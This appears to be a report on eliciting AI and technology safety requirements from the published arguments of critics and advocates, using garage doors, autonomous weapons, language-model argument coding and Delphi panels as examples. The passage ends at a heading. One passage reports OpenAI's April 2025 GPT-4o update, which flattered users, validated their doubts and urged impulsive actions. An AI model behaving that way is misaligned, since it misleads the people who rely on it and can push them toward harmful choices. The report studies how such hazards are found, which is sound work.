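# Building AI risk requirements from the writings of a technology's critics and advocates

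## Safety requirements and the two camps that argue over a technology

A safety requirement states what a system or its makers must or must not do, precisely enough for someone to check compliance. For a familiar product, these requirements usually come from manufacturers, regulators and standards bodies, who mostly agree on what counts as an accident. There is no such agreement about a disputed technology. Critics argue for restricting it and advocates argue for developing or using it, but both camps write at length about what could go wrong and what would make the technology acceptable. A list of requirements can be drawn from those arguments.

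Critics and advocates of a technology have different worries, so together they should name more dangers than either camp would alone. But if they have to agree on a text, they can also bargain away requirements that one camp dislikes. Whether the final list is fuller or weaker probably depends largely on the merging rule, which decides what enters the list when the camps differ, and in particular on whether each camp may only add requirements or may also strike out the other's.

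### From a hazard to a requirement

Safety engineers start with the loss they want to prevent and work backwards. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) defines a loss as an undesired or unplanned event that causes death, injury, property damage, pollution or similar harm. A hazard is an earlier state of the system, or set of conditions, that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "hazard" more broadly, for any event or activity that could cause harm, and reserves "risk" for the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Two people can therefore agree on a hazard but disagree widely about the risk, because they judge the harm's probability or severity differently.

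Thomas teaches a method that works from hazards to design. *E-LENS* (2025), a paper on assurance for AI ethics, sets out the steps: analysts look for control actions that would be unsafe, work out what could cause them, derive constraints that the system must respect, and turn those constraints into design recommendations and requirements.

With an electric garage door, for example, the loss is that the door crushes someone, perhaps a child, and the hazard is that it keeps closing while a person is underneath. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety Standard for Automatic Residential Garage Door Operators* (2015) covers every motor unit made for sale there since 1 January 1993. Except in the first foot of its downward travel, a closing door must begin to reverse within two seconds of touching an obstruction, and must then return to fully open. A tester checks this by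 laying a solid object one inch high on the floor under the door and running 50 open-and-close cycles, with the motor's force set to its maximum or to whatever setting is most severe. The standard specifies who must act (the manufacturer or importer, who certifies the product), what the door must do, how fast, and how to test it. A requirement that "garage doors should be safe for children" specifies none of the last three, so no manufacturer could be shown to have failed it.

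One hazard can lead to several requirements. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Safety Standard for Automatic Residential Garage Door Operators* (2018) also describes a back-up timer that reopens the door if it has not closed completely within 30 seconds, and a way to detach the motor by hand, which on most doors is a red handle.

Somebody has to think of the trapped child before any of this can happen. Elicitation is any procedure for getting requirements, or judgments about risk, from people or their writing.

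### Why nobody can prove a list complete

Hazard analysts commonly worry about whether they have thought of everything, according to *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023), which draws on industrial experience in health, rail, energy and other fields. Prompts, such as the phrase "stuck open" for a valve, help them think of hazards but can't show that the resulting list is complete. Showing that would require a second list already known to be complete, which would make the first unnecessary. Checklists have the same problem. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) allows a checklist of typical requirements but calls for experts to judge whether it is sufficient, so the result still depends on what those experts can imagine. *Incorporating Epistemic Uncertainty into the Safety Assurance of Socio-Technical Systems* (2017) warns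 that existing techniques tend to ignore the uncertainties nobody has identified.

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, checked the work of two teams from large English teaching hospitals for gaps. Each team had mapped how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics, and had listed what could fail at each step. The researchers compared these lists with 22 relevant incidents from three years of the hospitals' reports. Thirteen incidents were of types the teams had listed and nine were not. Seven of those nine were omitted doses, the most frequently reported failure.

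The missing item was very ordinary. The miss rate of nine in 22 shouldn't be treated as a general one, because 22 incidents is a small sample and hospital staff surely don't report everything. Methods exist for estimating how many hazards a list still lacks.

The incident reports ran up to January 2009 and the teams began work that year, so most or all of the evidence was already on file.

Products also change after the list is written. The 2018 garage door rule added requirements for doors operated through wireless or internet-connected devices. Even a perfect list from 1993 would have lacked the hazard of operating doors this way. General-purpose AI is a much harder case. Bengio and colleagues describe "open-ended domains", where so many situations are possible that developers typically cannot anticipate and test every use.

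### What each camp is placed to see

Advocates often know the system from the inside and know what people gain from it, but they can still fail to turn a known risk into a requirement. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then in use in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but a small trial showed that users liked it, and OpenAI went ahead. The company's published description of how its models should behave already discouraged sycophancy, but no check was attached to it, so it was not yet a requirement by the definition above.

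Interests matter as well as attention. Bengio and colleagues point out that when someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, the harm falls on the victim, so developers have too little incentive to invest in preventing it. A firm that delays a release for more testing may also lose customers to a less cautious rival.

Critics tend to start from the people who get hurt, which can help them spot a hazard early if they pay attention to what users report. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of AI safety research priorities, cites an analysis of posts on a ChatGPT discussion forum, where talk of attachment and emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before mainstream journalists reported on it. The people posting were users and presumably belonged to neither camp. A critic who read the forum could have identified the hazard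 months before one who relied on newspapers.

Critics have blind spots too. They are often outsiders, and Bengio and colleagues note that outside testers struggle with limited access to AI systems, though they can find things that company teams miss. Someone campaigning against a technology has little reason to count what people lose by going without it. Campaign groups also need supporters, and a dramatic hazard probably attracts more than a dull one like the omitted dose.

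All this makes it plausible that two camps would find more hazards than one camp would. Bengio and colleagues report that professionals commonly think risk analysis works better with independent review and perspectives from affected communities, but that view is weaker evidence than a count of hazards found would be.

Two camps could agree on a complete list of hazards and still want very different things done about them. Singapore AISI distinguishes specification (defining how a system should behave) from validation (checking whether that definition meets the needs of users, developers or society). People disagree about whether a definition meets those needs, and Singapore AISI calls that disagreement "a fundamentally unsolvable problem".

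### Coverage, strength and dilution

Coverage is the share of the real hazards that a list of requirements addresses:

coverage = hazards addressed ÷ real hazards

Nobody knows the total number of hazards, so a list's true coverage can't be calculated. Suppose one camp's list addresses six hazards, the other camp adds three, and three more exist that neither has thought of. Combining the lists raises coverage from 50% (6/12) to 75% (9/12). Measured against only the nine known hazards, coverage would appear to rise from 67% to 100%. Any figure based only on known hazards overstates coverage unless every hazard is known.

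The strength of a requirement is how much it demands, from nothing to full prohibition. A requirement that a garage door reverse within two seconds is stronger than one that allows five seconds, and a ban on powered doors would be stronger than either.

Dilution is the loss of strength when camps combine their lists. Negotiators could delete the 30-second timer, or replace "within two seconds" with "promptly". They could also exempt doors in existing houses, lengthen two seconds to five, or delay the starting date by ten years. Deletion can also lower coverage if no other requirement dealt with the same hazard. The other changes may leave the number of hazards covered unchanged.

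This is why coverage and strength should be measured separately. In the example above, the merged list could reach 75% coverage while every requirement on it became vaguer, and someone counting hazards would report an improvement. Multiplying coverage by strength would be no better. Shebl and colleagues object to a similar score in hospital safety, which multiplies ratings for severity, probability and detectability. The ratings are only ranks, so their products mean very little. Ratings of 3, 8 and 8 give a score of 192, as do ratings of 8, 3 and 8, but one more point of severity adds 64 to the first score and only 24 to the second. Ratings of strength would also be ranks.

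A stronger requirement is not always better. It can be so strict that its burdens outweigh the harm it prevents, and loosening it would still count as dilution. "Dilution" describes only the change to the text, so a claim that the change was a mistake needs a separate argument.

### Seeing risk and wanting restriction

A large survey on military AI suggests that the amount of risk people see in a technology does not separate its critics from its advocates, at least among the general public. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), the polling firm Ipsos questioned 9,000 people in January 2026, with 1,000 each in the United States, China, Taiwan, Britain, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland. The researchers had registered their predictions beforehand. Respondents rated on a seven-point scale how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from analysing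 satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. They also said how far they expected AI in general to bring benefits, and how far they expected it to eliminate jobs, take control of people's lives, help parties manipulate voters or threaten humanity's existence.

Jungherr and colleagues found that, with other attitudes held constant, people who saw more risk in AI were modestly more supportive of military AI, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Each extra point of perceived risk went with 0.10 points more support (95% interval 0.08 to 0.12). Moving from the bottom of the risk scale to the top would add about 0.6 points, compared with 2.7 for the same move on perceived benefits, which had a coefficient of 0.45. The coefficient for hawkish views on the use of force was 0.17.

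Of the six uses, people gave machines that kill on their own the lowest rating in all nine countries. The researchers also analysed this use separately, though they had not registered that analysis in advance. People who objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions were less supportive of it (a standardised coefficient of −0.17), although that objection had barely predicted support across all six uses together. Yet people who saw more AI risk still supported it more (0.19).

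Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some respondents may think AI is dangerous but still support it because they expect rival states to use it and conclude that their own side needs it. Alternatively, a high risk score may just reflect a belief that AI will have large effects, both good and bad. A survey taken at one moment can't separate these explanations or show what causes what, and members of the public may not resemble the people who write manifestos and position papers. Still, anyone who recruits "critics" by picking high scorers on a risk questionnaire could end up with mostly advocates, so it is safer to sort people by what they want done with the technology.

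### Four ways to draw requirements out

Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed ten risk assessment techniques from other industries and advised AI companies not to rely on any single one. Four routes are especially useful when the people who hold the knowledge are at odds:

- Researchers can code published texts, marking each passage in which a critic or an advocate names a harm or a condition and rewriting it as a requirement.
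- A Delphi study is a survey in rounds, in which anonymous experts see one another's answers and reasons and may revise their own.
- In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree carry out a joint study, having agreed in advance on what evidence would count.
- With assigned opposition, an organiser tells some participants to argue against a proposal, whatever they personally believe.

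## Turning published arguments into requirements

Coding published texts is probably the cheapest of the four routes, because the writers don't have to agree to take part. It also catches what each camp wanted before any bargaining began. The trouble is that both camps write to persuade, and few of their sentences state who must do what or how anyone could check. A team can get from such texts to requirements in five steps:

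1. Choose texts from each camp by a rule written down beforehand, so that other people could repeat the selection.
2. Split each argument into its claim, grounds, assumption and rebuttal.
3. Turn an objection into a hazard and a constraint, and a promise into a level of performance that somebody has to demonstrate.
4. Record where each requirement came from: the text, the page, the camp, and whether the writer stated it or the coder inferred it.
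5. Mark the conflicts between requirements without settling them.

Claim, grounds, assumption and rebuttal come from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's book *The Uses of Argument* (1958). Suppose a manufacturer claims that a garage door is safe around children. The grounds are that it reversed in all 50 test cycles. The assumption, which Toulmin called the warrant, is that a door that reverses on a solid block will also reverse on a child. The rebuttal is a circumstance in which the claim would fail, for instance if someone has disabled the reversing mechanism since the test. (Toulmin's full scheme also has a qualifier, such as "probably", and backing for the warrant.)

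An argument's assumption and rebuttal are often the most useful parts for finding hazards. A test that uses a block assumes that a child would set off the mechanism in the same way. If that is false, the test has missed a hazard. The rebuttal, that the mechanism might be disabled, suggests a requirement for installers or owners.

Promises take more work to turn into requirements than objections do. An advocate's promise that a machine will be more accurate than a person doesn't bind anyone. The matching requirement would oblige the maker to show that the machine has a lower error rate than the person on the same task in the same conditions.

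### Two texts on autonomous weapons

In *Making the Case* (2016), written ahead of a UN arms conference, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic ask states to prohibit the development, production and use of weapons that would select and attack targets without meaningful human control over individual attacks. The philosopher Zając rejects a universal ban in *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* (2024), published in the military ethics journal *Ethik und Militär*, but agrees that no state should deploy such a weapon unless it has passed rigorous, realistic tests.

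One text per camp is enough to show how the method works, but not to describe each camp's views. Zając notes, for example, that some prominent supporters of a ban already accept that certain autonomous weapons could comply with the law of war.

The Human Rights Watch text lists 16 "contentions" from opponents of a ban, whom it calls "critics", and follows each with a "rebuttal" giving Human Rights Watch's own claim. Those critics count as advocates in this report, so coding by the text's labels would put much of it in the wrong camp.

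The opening argument splits like this:

- **Claim:** fully autonomous weapons would probably be unable to comply reliably with the law of war.
- **Grounds:** telling a fighter from a civilian or a surrendering soldier means reading intentions from tone of voice, facial expression and body language, and many fighters hide who they are.
- **Assumption:** a machine that people must program in advance cannot read those cues in situations nobody foresaw.
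- **Rebuttal:** the claim would fail if future machines could do this, which Human Rights Watch considers highly unlikely.

The loss is an unlawful killing. The hazard is that the weapon has classed a civilian, or a wounded or surrendering soldier, as a target. The constraint is that the weapon must not attack such people. The draft requirement is that no state may deploy the weapon until trials that simulate surrender, injury and concealment show that its rate of wrongful attacks is below a stated figure. Human Rights Watch gives no figure, and neither does Zając, who asks only for tests that are "appropriately rigorous". The coder should leave a visible blank for the figure, and the requirement stays a draft until somebody fills it in.

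Zając claims that at least some autonomous weapons could obey the law of war, using air combat as the main example. The grounds are that airspace closed to civilian traffic contains only military aircraft, and that the crew of a modern fighter has no practical way to surrender except by bailing out. This assumes that the airspace is in fact closed and that the weapon attacks only inside it. Zając also offers a rebuttal, that use outside the zone, through a commander's decision or a malfunction, would probably be problematic. Two requirements follow. Commanders must confirm that the zone is closed to civilians, and the maker must demonstrate in realistic trials that the weapon does not attack beyond it. Zając does not state either requirement in that form, so the record should mark both as inferred.

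Human Rights Watch considers use outside the approved setting likely. It cites the precedent of cluster munitions, whose defenders often said that forces could lawfully use them against a military target in an empty desert. Forces then used them widely in populated areas, including in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006.

Coding the rest of both texts in this way gives a list like the following.

| Draft requirement | Human Rights Watch | Zając | Possible check |
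|---|---|---|---|
| States keep out of service any weapon that cannot reliably obey the law of war | Supports | Supports | Realistic trials; pass mark missing |
| States review and test each design before deployment | Calls stronger reviews a worthy goal, but not enough | Supports | Review and test records |
| States act on the danger of arms races and instability | Supports, through a ban | Accepts a need for regulation, doubts that a ban would help | Neither gives one |
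| A person controls each individual attack | Supports | Rejects as a general rule, by implication | Records of who decided |
| A person answers in law for any unlawful killing | Supports | Silent | Whether the law identifies that person |
| Nobody develops or produces the weapons | Supports | Rejects | Inspection |
| States keep useful defensive weapons unless there is a strong reason to give them up | Disputes the advantage | Supports | Comparison with weapons that people control |

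A source's silence on an issue needs its own entry. Zając's article does not discuss legal accountability, so recording it as opposition or consent would invent a conflict or an agreement.

Human Rights Watch and Zając both treat compliance with the law of war as necessary, but only Zając would let a weapon into service because it had passed a test of compliance. A coder who wrote "both camps support realistic testing" would wrongly record Human Rights Watch as supporting deployment under conditions. The two agree only that designs that fail should be kept out of service, though that might still cover a lot of designs. Zając suspects that many will fail, particularly those that rely on machine learning, and thinks it possible that for a time all of them will. Although Zając opposes a ban, Zając also expects arms makers and interested militaries to press for a lower standard when that happens.

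Some useful requirements emerge only from comparing the texts. Zając admits that the military value of these weapons is "somewhat speculative" but assumes a significant advantage for the sake of argument. Human Rights Watch responds to claims of such an advantage by arguing that semi-autonomous weapons, in which a person still decides to fire, already offer precision and keep soldiers out of danger. Together, these arguments suggest that a developer should have to demonstrate an advantage over semi-autonomous weapons, though that test appears in neither text.

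People in the same camp also disagree. Human Rights Watch cites an opponent of a ban who offered strikes on mobile nuclear missile launchers as a good use for autonomous weapons, but Zając thinks attacks on nuclear deterrent forces are the most convincing strategic worry.

### An objection that no test can satisfy

Human Rights Watch also objects that a machine should not decide to kill a person, however well it performs. Its reason is that a machine cannot understand the value of a life or bear moral responsibility for taking one. The assumption is that only a being capable of both may make the decision. In Toulmin's terms, the argument has no technical rebuttal, because Human Rights Watch holds that "no technological improvements can solve the fundamental problem".

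A coder can find objections of this kind by asking whether the writer would withdraw them if the machine worked perfectly. Human Rights Watch already identifies the accountability gap, the moral objections and a potential arms race as dangers that do not depend on how the technology develops. The accountability gap might call for a legal rule that identifies who must answer for a death, and an arms race might call for a treaty limit.

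The moral objection becomes a rule that a human must make every decision to kill. This counts as a requirement because an inspector could check whether a person made the decision. No level of test performance can satisfy it. The rule also removes the feature that makes these weapons autonomous, so it amounts to prohibiting them.

Zając thinks the objection fails because soldiers who follow the law of war already respect their enemies' human worth as far as they can when those enemies are trying to kill people. Zając adds that supporters of a ban have not specified what further duty an autonomous weapon would violate, and that a duty of mercy would put other people in danger. Zając also argues that reasons for giving up a major defensive technology should rest on universally accepted values and apply to other weapons too.

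This is a serious challenge, and I don't think a coder can resolve it. Zając's standard is one camp's view of which objections should count, and a coder who applied it would remove the requirement before anyone else saw it. The objection also has public support. In a 2015 international survey of 1,002 people that Human Rights Watch cites, 34% said their main reason for rejecting the weapons was that humans should always make life-and-death decisions.

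Converting the objection into something an engineer can build is a tempting mistake. Some roboticists have proposed an "ethical governor", software meant to check a weapon's decisions against legal and ethical rules. Human Rights Watch says that anyone is extremely unlikely to design one, and that even artificial moral judgement would not make a weapon a moral agent.

*Post-Westgate SWAT* (Nyagudi, 2013) made roughly this conversion in an early attempt to draw a design framework from published arguments. Nyagudi, a security analyst in Nairobi, self-published the monograph weeks after the September 2013 terrorist attack at the city's Westgate mall. The title page describes it as peer-reviewed but lists only one reader, who worked in Kenya's police reform directorate.

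The method was grounded theory, in which researchers build their categories from the material and revise them as they read. Nyagudi planned to search libraries and databases, score the sources for relevance, catalogue them, read them repeatedly and write working summaries. The next step was to use further sources to support or disprove those summaries before sending a draft to readers. The reading list covered both sides of the debate. It included the launch statement of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch's 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, alongside military journals, a US Defense Department directive and an article by two scholars at the US Naval War College.

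Nyagudi gives neither the relevance scores nor a record of which passages led to which features, so nobody can repeat the work or see what was left out. The results do show how Nyagudi handled the critics' objections. Nyagudi turned humanitarian concerns into a list of technical remedies, such as extra checks on targets, quality standards and software that would abort an operation when something unforeseen happened. Nyagudi responded to the proposed ban with a forecast, judging an effective ban highly unlikely and warning that any state ratifying one would put its own forces at a disadvantage. The list of barriers to adoption includes "resistance from human rights activists".

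Nyagudi even credited Human Rights Watch's 2012 report, subtitled *The Case against Killer Robots*, with suggesting the ethical governor, almost certainly mistaking a description for an endorsement. Recording the page, speaker and stance for each item would have made the error easy to catch. But correcting it would not have restored the ban, because one person with a settled view on the ban controlled both what went into the list and what came out.

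### What larger reviews count

Using more texts reduces dependence on any one writer, but the rule for selecting them can unintentionally exclude a camp. Pekarev (2021), in *Working Towards Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reviewed arguments for and against these weapons in journal articles from 2015 to 2020. A search of the Web of Science database found 274 publications, and narrower criteria left 41. Restricting the review to indexed journal articles makes it easy to repeat but excludes campaign reports such as Human Rights Watch's.

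*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a database of risks from existing lists and frameworks, has a similar gap. Its March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks extracted from 74 documents. The researchers found 17,288 records, used machine learning to decide which to screen, read 91 documents in full and kept 43, then added 31 that people had recommended. They excluded commentaries, editorials and anything devoted to a single category of risk, such as a text about autonomous weapons alone. These rules suited their purpose of comparing broad classifications, but a team looking for the camps' own demands would need different ones.

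Pekarev found 22 concerns across 41 articles and coded each article 1 or 0 for whether it mentioned each concern. The articles mentioned an average of 6.3 concerns. The law of war came up in 33 articles, responsibility in 28, life-and-death decisions in 27, human control in 25, accountability in 23, human dignity in 18, and arms races or proliferation in 16.

An article gets a 1 for discussing a concern, whichever side it takes, so one arguing that machines would obey the law better than frightened soldiers counts the same as one arguing that machines could never obey it. Some categories also overlap, since "predictability" and "unpredictability" have separate rows. Pekarev's argument that more articles would probably not change the most common concerns seems fair, but three of the 22 concerns appeared in only one article each, so a larger sample could well turn up more rare ones. Pekarev,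 like Nyagudi, also assumed that a pre-emptive ban was unrealistic.

Slattery and colleagues made their risks much easier to trace to the sources. They copied each risk as closely as possible to the original wording, noted page numbers, and coded what each document presented without guessing at what its writers meant. They then sorted the risks into seven domains with 24 subdomains. The average framework mentioned only eight subdomains, and the broadest mentioned 20. Risks from interactions between AI systems appeared in 7% of frameworks, and the welfare of AI systems in 3%. So even people trying to write a general list usually leave out most of the categories others have identified.

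The 1,725 entries overlap because many frameworks name the same danger. It is harder to spot when one word names different dangers. Slattery and colleagues point out that "privacy" can refer to a model leaking personal data from its training material or to freedom from government surveillance. If an advocate means the leak and a critic means the surveillance, a coder who matches words will wrongly record that they agree.

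Five people divided the extraction and worked individually, and a single reviewer coded each risk, with discussion where needed. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that duplicating both steps would reduce the chance of error or bias. The database also has no ratings of likelihood or severity.

The repository's entries are risks, which still have to be turned into requirements. For each risk, the repository records whether the source document attributes it to a human or an AI system, and whether the harm comes before or after release. A coder can use this to start working out who must act and when, though the party that causes a harm is not always the one best placed to prevent it.

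### Language models as coders

People cannot read everything that two camps publish, so some researchers have used language models to split up the material. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) applied several models to interviews about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast to compare optimists with pessimists, often called "boomers" and "doomers". They first released the study in December 2025, and a September 2026 revision extends it to episodes up to March 2026.

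Models first summarized each guest's remarks. A DeepSeek model and a Claude model then separately broke the summary into conclusions and premises. GPT-4.1 compared their work with the summary and made the final choice. A conventional program checked the format and sent faulty output back for repair.

Each premise got one of five labels: a definition, a current fact, a forecast, a causal belief or an evaluation of what is good or bad. The scheme resembles Toulmin's but sorts premises by the kind of statement they are. It also records which premises the guest left unstated. Of the 1,943 conclusions about AI risk, 76% relied on at least one unstated premise. Guests left about a third of their causal beliefs and 42.5% of their evaluations unstated, compared with fewer than a tenth of their facts.

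To find disagreements, Koçak and colleagues paired every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs on existential risk. They used the models to check whether one person could consistently hold both conclusions, and the models classified 82% of the pairs as incompatible. They then used the models to find the premises that clashed and mark the "roots", the disagreements that would remain even if the speakers settled the others.

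In the existential risk debate, 40.1% of the roots of disagreement were causal, compared with the 28.6% that Koçak and colleagues would expect if disagreements followed the mix of premises. Forecasts made up 25.7% (10.7% expected) and evaluations 11.1% (16.6% expected). In the jobs debate, 47.8% of the roots were forecasts and 6.7% were evaluations. According to the abstract of the earlier INSEAD working paper version of *Why They Disagree*, neither debate involved significant disagreement about moral values.

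The revision adds a debate on AI and human relationships, where the pattern looks different. Evaluations made up 33.4% of all disagreements, compared with an expected 25.6%, although the sample was small and the difference was not statistically significant. In one pair, Eugenia Kuyda argued that conversational AI can reduce loneliness, while Andrew Huberman preferred real human interaction. Huberman questioned whether comfort from an artificial partner counts as the same good, but he did not contest the reductions Kuyda had measured. A better loneliness score would therefore not answer his objection, just as a better targeting score would not answer that of Human Rights Watch.

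The type of disagreement therefore affects what kind of requirement can help. Yann LeCun, an optimist, expects AI to improve gradually enough for people to add safeguards as it develops, while Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, expects systems that modify themselves and for which no safety guarantee holds. LeCun's forecast can become a performance level that requires developers to show that safeguards work on the present system before they build a more capable one. It could also become a conditional requirement, which takes effect only if a stated test result or event occurs. One example is a halt if capability jumps by more than a set amount. Yampolskiy would presumably consider both insufficient, because he thinks permanent control is impossible.

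I would not extend the finding to other disputes, because the guests were mostly experts or close to it, and the programme tends towards scientific and technical argument. By contrast, two thirds of the articles in Pekarev's review of autonomous weapons raised the issue of delegating life-and-death decisions.

### Errors that machines make

Koçak and colleagues had two doctoral students extract arguments from 30 summaries and then judge the models' versions. In November 2025, at least one student had reservations about 11 of 109 chains of reasoning (about 10%). In June 2026, after changes to the system, they had reservations about four of 200 (2%) and reported no invented content.

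That is a good result for extraction, but the check had limits. The students worked from the machine-made summaries, so they could not notice anything that the summarising step had already lost or changed. They used the same 30 summaries both times, which makes the second check less independent than a fresh sample would have been. The check also covered only extraction, while the finding about causes and values depends on later steps too, in which models decided which premises clashed and what type of clash it was. For those steps Koçak and colleagues report how often the models agreed with one another, which would not reveal a mistake they shared.

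An omission that is harmless when mapping a debate can be serious when listing hazards. One student had extracted, as a separate conclusion of the AI researcher Andrew Ng, that AI and the internet would drive inequality and concentrate power. The models had treated this as support for another of his conclusions, that debates about aligning very advanced AI are a distraction. The student thought this reasonable. But anyone who collected hazards from the conclusions alone would have missed this one, which Ng had volunteered despite being an optimist.

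Assigning each speaker to a single camp loses information in a similar way. The roboticist Sergey Levine said that current risks come more from unreliable systems and human misuse than from overly capable systems. Koçak and colleagues coded this as optimistic about existential risk and pessimistic about reliability. Of the 1,047 conclusions that covered several topics, 174 expressed different outlooks on different topics.

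A model that fills in a writer's unstated premises can attribute to the writer something they would deny. Slattery and colleagues avoided this by coding only what the documents presented, but they therefore missed what everyone took for granted. For requirements, I would keep the inferred premises but mark them as inferred, and I would not count a camp as agreeing with one until someone from that camp had confirmed it.

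Missed hazards are also harder to correct than invented ones. A reviewer can delete an invented hazard in a minute after checking the cited page, but a missed hazard leaves no entry to check. Human reviewers should therefore sample passages that the machine left unmarked in the original texts, as well as the entries it produced.

### When one camp publishes more

Taking an equal number of texts from critics and advocates, the usual remedy when one camp has published more, can reduce coverage of hazards. If critics have published 200 texts and advocates 20, a quota of 20 each discards 180 critical texts, any of which might describe a hazard that no other text mentions. Equal numbers do help when the aim is to compare how the camps argue.

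Reading all 220 texts avoids that loss but creates another problem if frequency decides which hazards stay. Suppose 10 of the 20 advocates' texts raise a hazard and no critic does. The hazard appears in 50% of the advocates' texts but only 4.5% of all the texts, so a rule that keeps only hazards found in at least 10% of texts would delete it. It is safer to read each camp's texts until new ones stop adding hazards, report each camp's counts separately, and never use the counts to remove a hazard.

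Repetition inflates the counts as well. Human Rights Watch's 2016 text updates and expands a 2014 paper, so treating the two as independent would count many arguments twice. How much a camp writes may also affect how many different arguments it seems to have. In the jobs debate, Koçak and colleagues grouped 66 optimistic conclusions into 25 causal mechanisms and 36 pessimistic ones into 13, almost the same ratio. On existential risk, however, the pessimistic side had more conclusions (106 to 87) but fewer mechanisms (32 to 38).

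No rule for sampling published texts can capture what a camp doesn't publish. Human Rights Watch reported in 2016 that fewer than 30 states were known to have a process for reviewing the legality of new weapons, and that none was known to have disclosed a review that rejected a weapon. The people who conduct those reviews may know of failures that appear in no article or campaign report. A coder working only from published texts also can't ask an author what pass mark they would accept, and neither Human Rights Watch nor Zając gives one.

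## Delphi studies with divided panels

A Delphi study can ask people about things their published texts leave out, such as the rate of wrongful attacks they would accept from an autonomous weapon. After the last round, the organisers usually report one group answer and a measure of agreement, so the result depends heavily on who sits on the panel.

### Four questionnaires from RAND

The Delphi method comes from RAND, a Californian think tank that then worked mostly on military questions. In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, Dalkey and Helmer (1963) described an early trial and gave its aim as "the most reliable opinion consensus" of a group of experts.

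Early studies often asked for numbers, such as the year in which a technology would arrive. Dalkey (1967), in *Delphi*, sets out a typical exercise, and Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (the same Helmer, under a longer surname), describes one with four questionnaires. The sequence is roughly this:

1. Each expert answers privately. The organisers calculate the median and the interquartile range, which spans the middle half of the answers.
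2. The experts see both figures and may change their answers. The organisers ask anyone outside the range for reasons.
3. Everyone reads a summary of those reasons, may argue against them, and may change their answer again.
4. Everyone reads the counter-arguments and gives a final answer.

The group's answer is the median of the panelists' final answers. No panelist has to accept it, and Dalkey describes a remaining spread of opinion as the normal outcome.

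Dalkey explains the Delphi design as a response to the problems of committees. Psychologists had found that the person who talks most tends to sway the group, and that success in swaying it had no significant correlation with competence. Anonymous answers remove that person's advantage. Controlled feedback, in which the organisers decide what goes back to the panel, cuts out irrelevant and repeated material. Taking the median of the answers means nobody has to compromise on a joint one.

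Anonymity probably matters even more when the panel contains two camps, because it lets a campaigner or a company's employee concede a point without colleagues finding out.

Asking for reasons only from panellists whose answers fall outside the middle half works badly with a divided panel. Suppose 20 people rate how responsible AI developers are for some risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). If 18 critics answer 5 and two advocates answer 2, the middle half of the answers are all 5s, so the organisers ask only the two advocates to explain themselves. If ten critics answer 5 and ten advocates answer 2, the middle half runs from 2 to 5, so nobody falls outside it and nobody has to give reasons, even though the panel is evenly split.

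### A Delphi for advocates

Murray Turoff, an operations research analyst for the US government, introduced a different version, the Policy Delphi, in 1969 and reported on it in 1970. Turoff explains in *The Delphi Method* (Linstone and Turoff, 1975) that it is meant to produce "the strongest possible opposing views" on a policy question. Turoff thought such questions have no experts, "only informed advocates and referees", and that a decision-maker wants to see the options and the evidence for each, rather than have a panel make the decision.

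A Policy Delphi has six phases. The organisers formulate the issue, collect the options, record the panel's initial positions, and ask the reasons for any disagreement. The panel then evaluates those reasons and finally reconsiders the options. Panellists rate each option for desirability and feasibility, and each supporting argument for importance and for confidence that it is valid. They can decline to judge an item, but the scales have no neutral point because Turoff wanted people to think an issue through until they could take a side.

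Rating desirability and feasibility separately would be useful for safety requirements. Two panelists may oppose a rule that a human must approve every attack, one because it would slow a defensive weapon and the other because nobody could enforce it. A single score for support would hide this difference, which matters because a better inspection method might persuade only the second panelist.

Turoff also found that votes were very sensitive to wording, and advised organisers to enter any suggested rewording as a new item. If someone wants "within two seconds" changed to "promptly", the panel votes on both versions, and readers can see how much support the weaker one gained. If the organiser edited the original instead, readers couldn't tell that it had been weakened.

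The US Office of Emergency Preparedness and RAND ran a study of this kind on civil defence in 1970. The first questionnaire had about 70 items, some of which asked panellists to circle "should" or "should not" and then write the strongest arguments for the various sides. The panel sent back about eight times as much material as it had received. So much material means a lot of work for everyone involved, and it gives the organisers considerable power over what to condense.

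Turoff argued for four or more rounds when people hold strong views. Such people tend to assume at first that their opponents have misunderstood the problem and that a few comments will correct them. They learn only from the third questionnaire that the other side thinks it has valid points too, and only then start to write careful arguments. A panel can also begin in agreement and end in disagreement, after its members discover that the issue is more complicated than they thought. This could be the most useful result for someone collecting hazards, though it would be a failure in an exercise meant to produce consensus.

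To show where groups differ, Jerry Schneider, who used the method for highway planning around Seattle, proposed a measure of polarization. It takes the average rating of each subgroup and adds up the absolute differences between every pair:

polarization = sum of |average of group A − average of group B| over all pairs of groups

With two groups, the score is the gap between their averages. With three or more, it is the sum of the gaps between every pair, so groups averaging 5, 4 and 2 would score 1 + 3 + 2 = 6. The score tends to grow with the number of groups, so it is good for comparing items within a study but not for comparing studies.

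Schneider's measure works only with groups that the organisers have defined. Some later variants, often called disaggregative Delphis, use cluster analysis to find panellists who answered alike, and report each cluster's position separately. This can reveal unexpected divisions, including ones within a camp, but the clusters may not match the camps at all.

### What 272 experts said about AI

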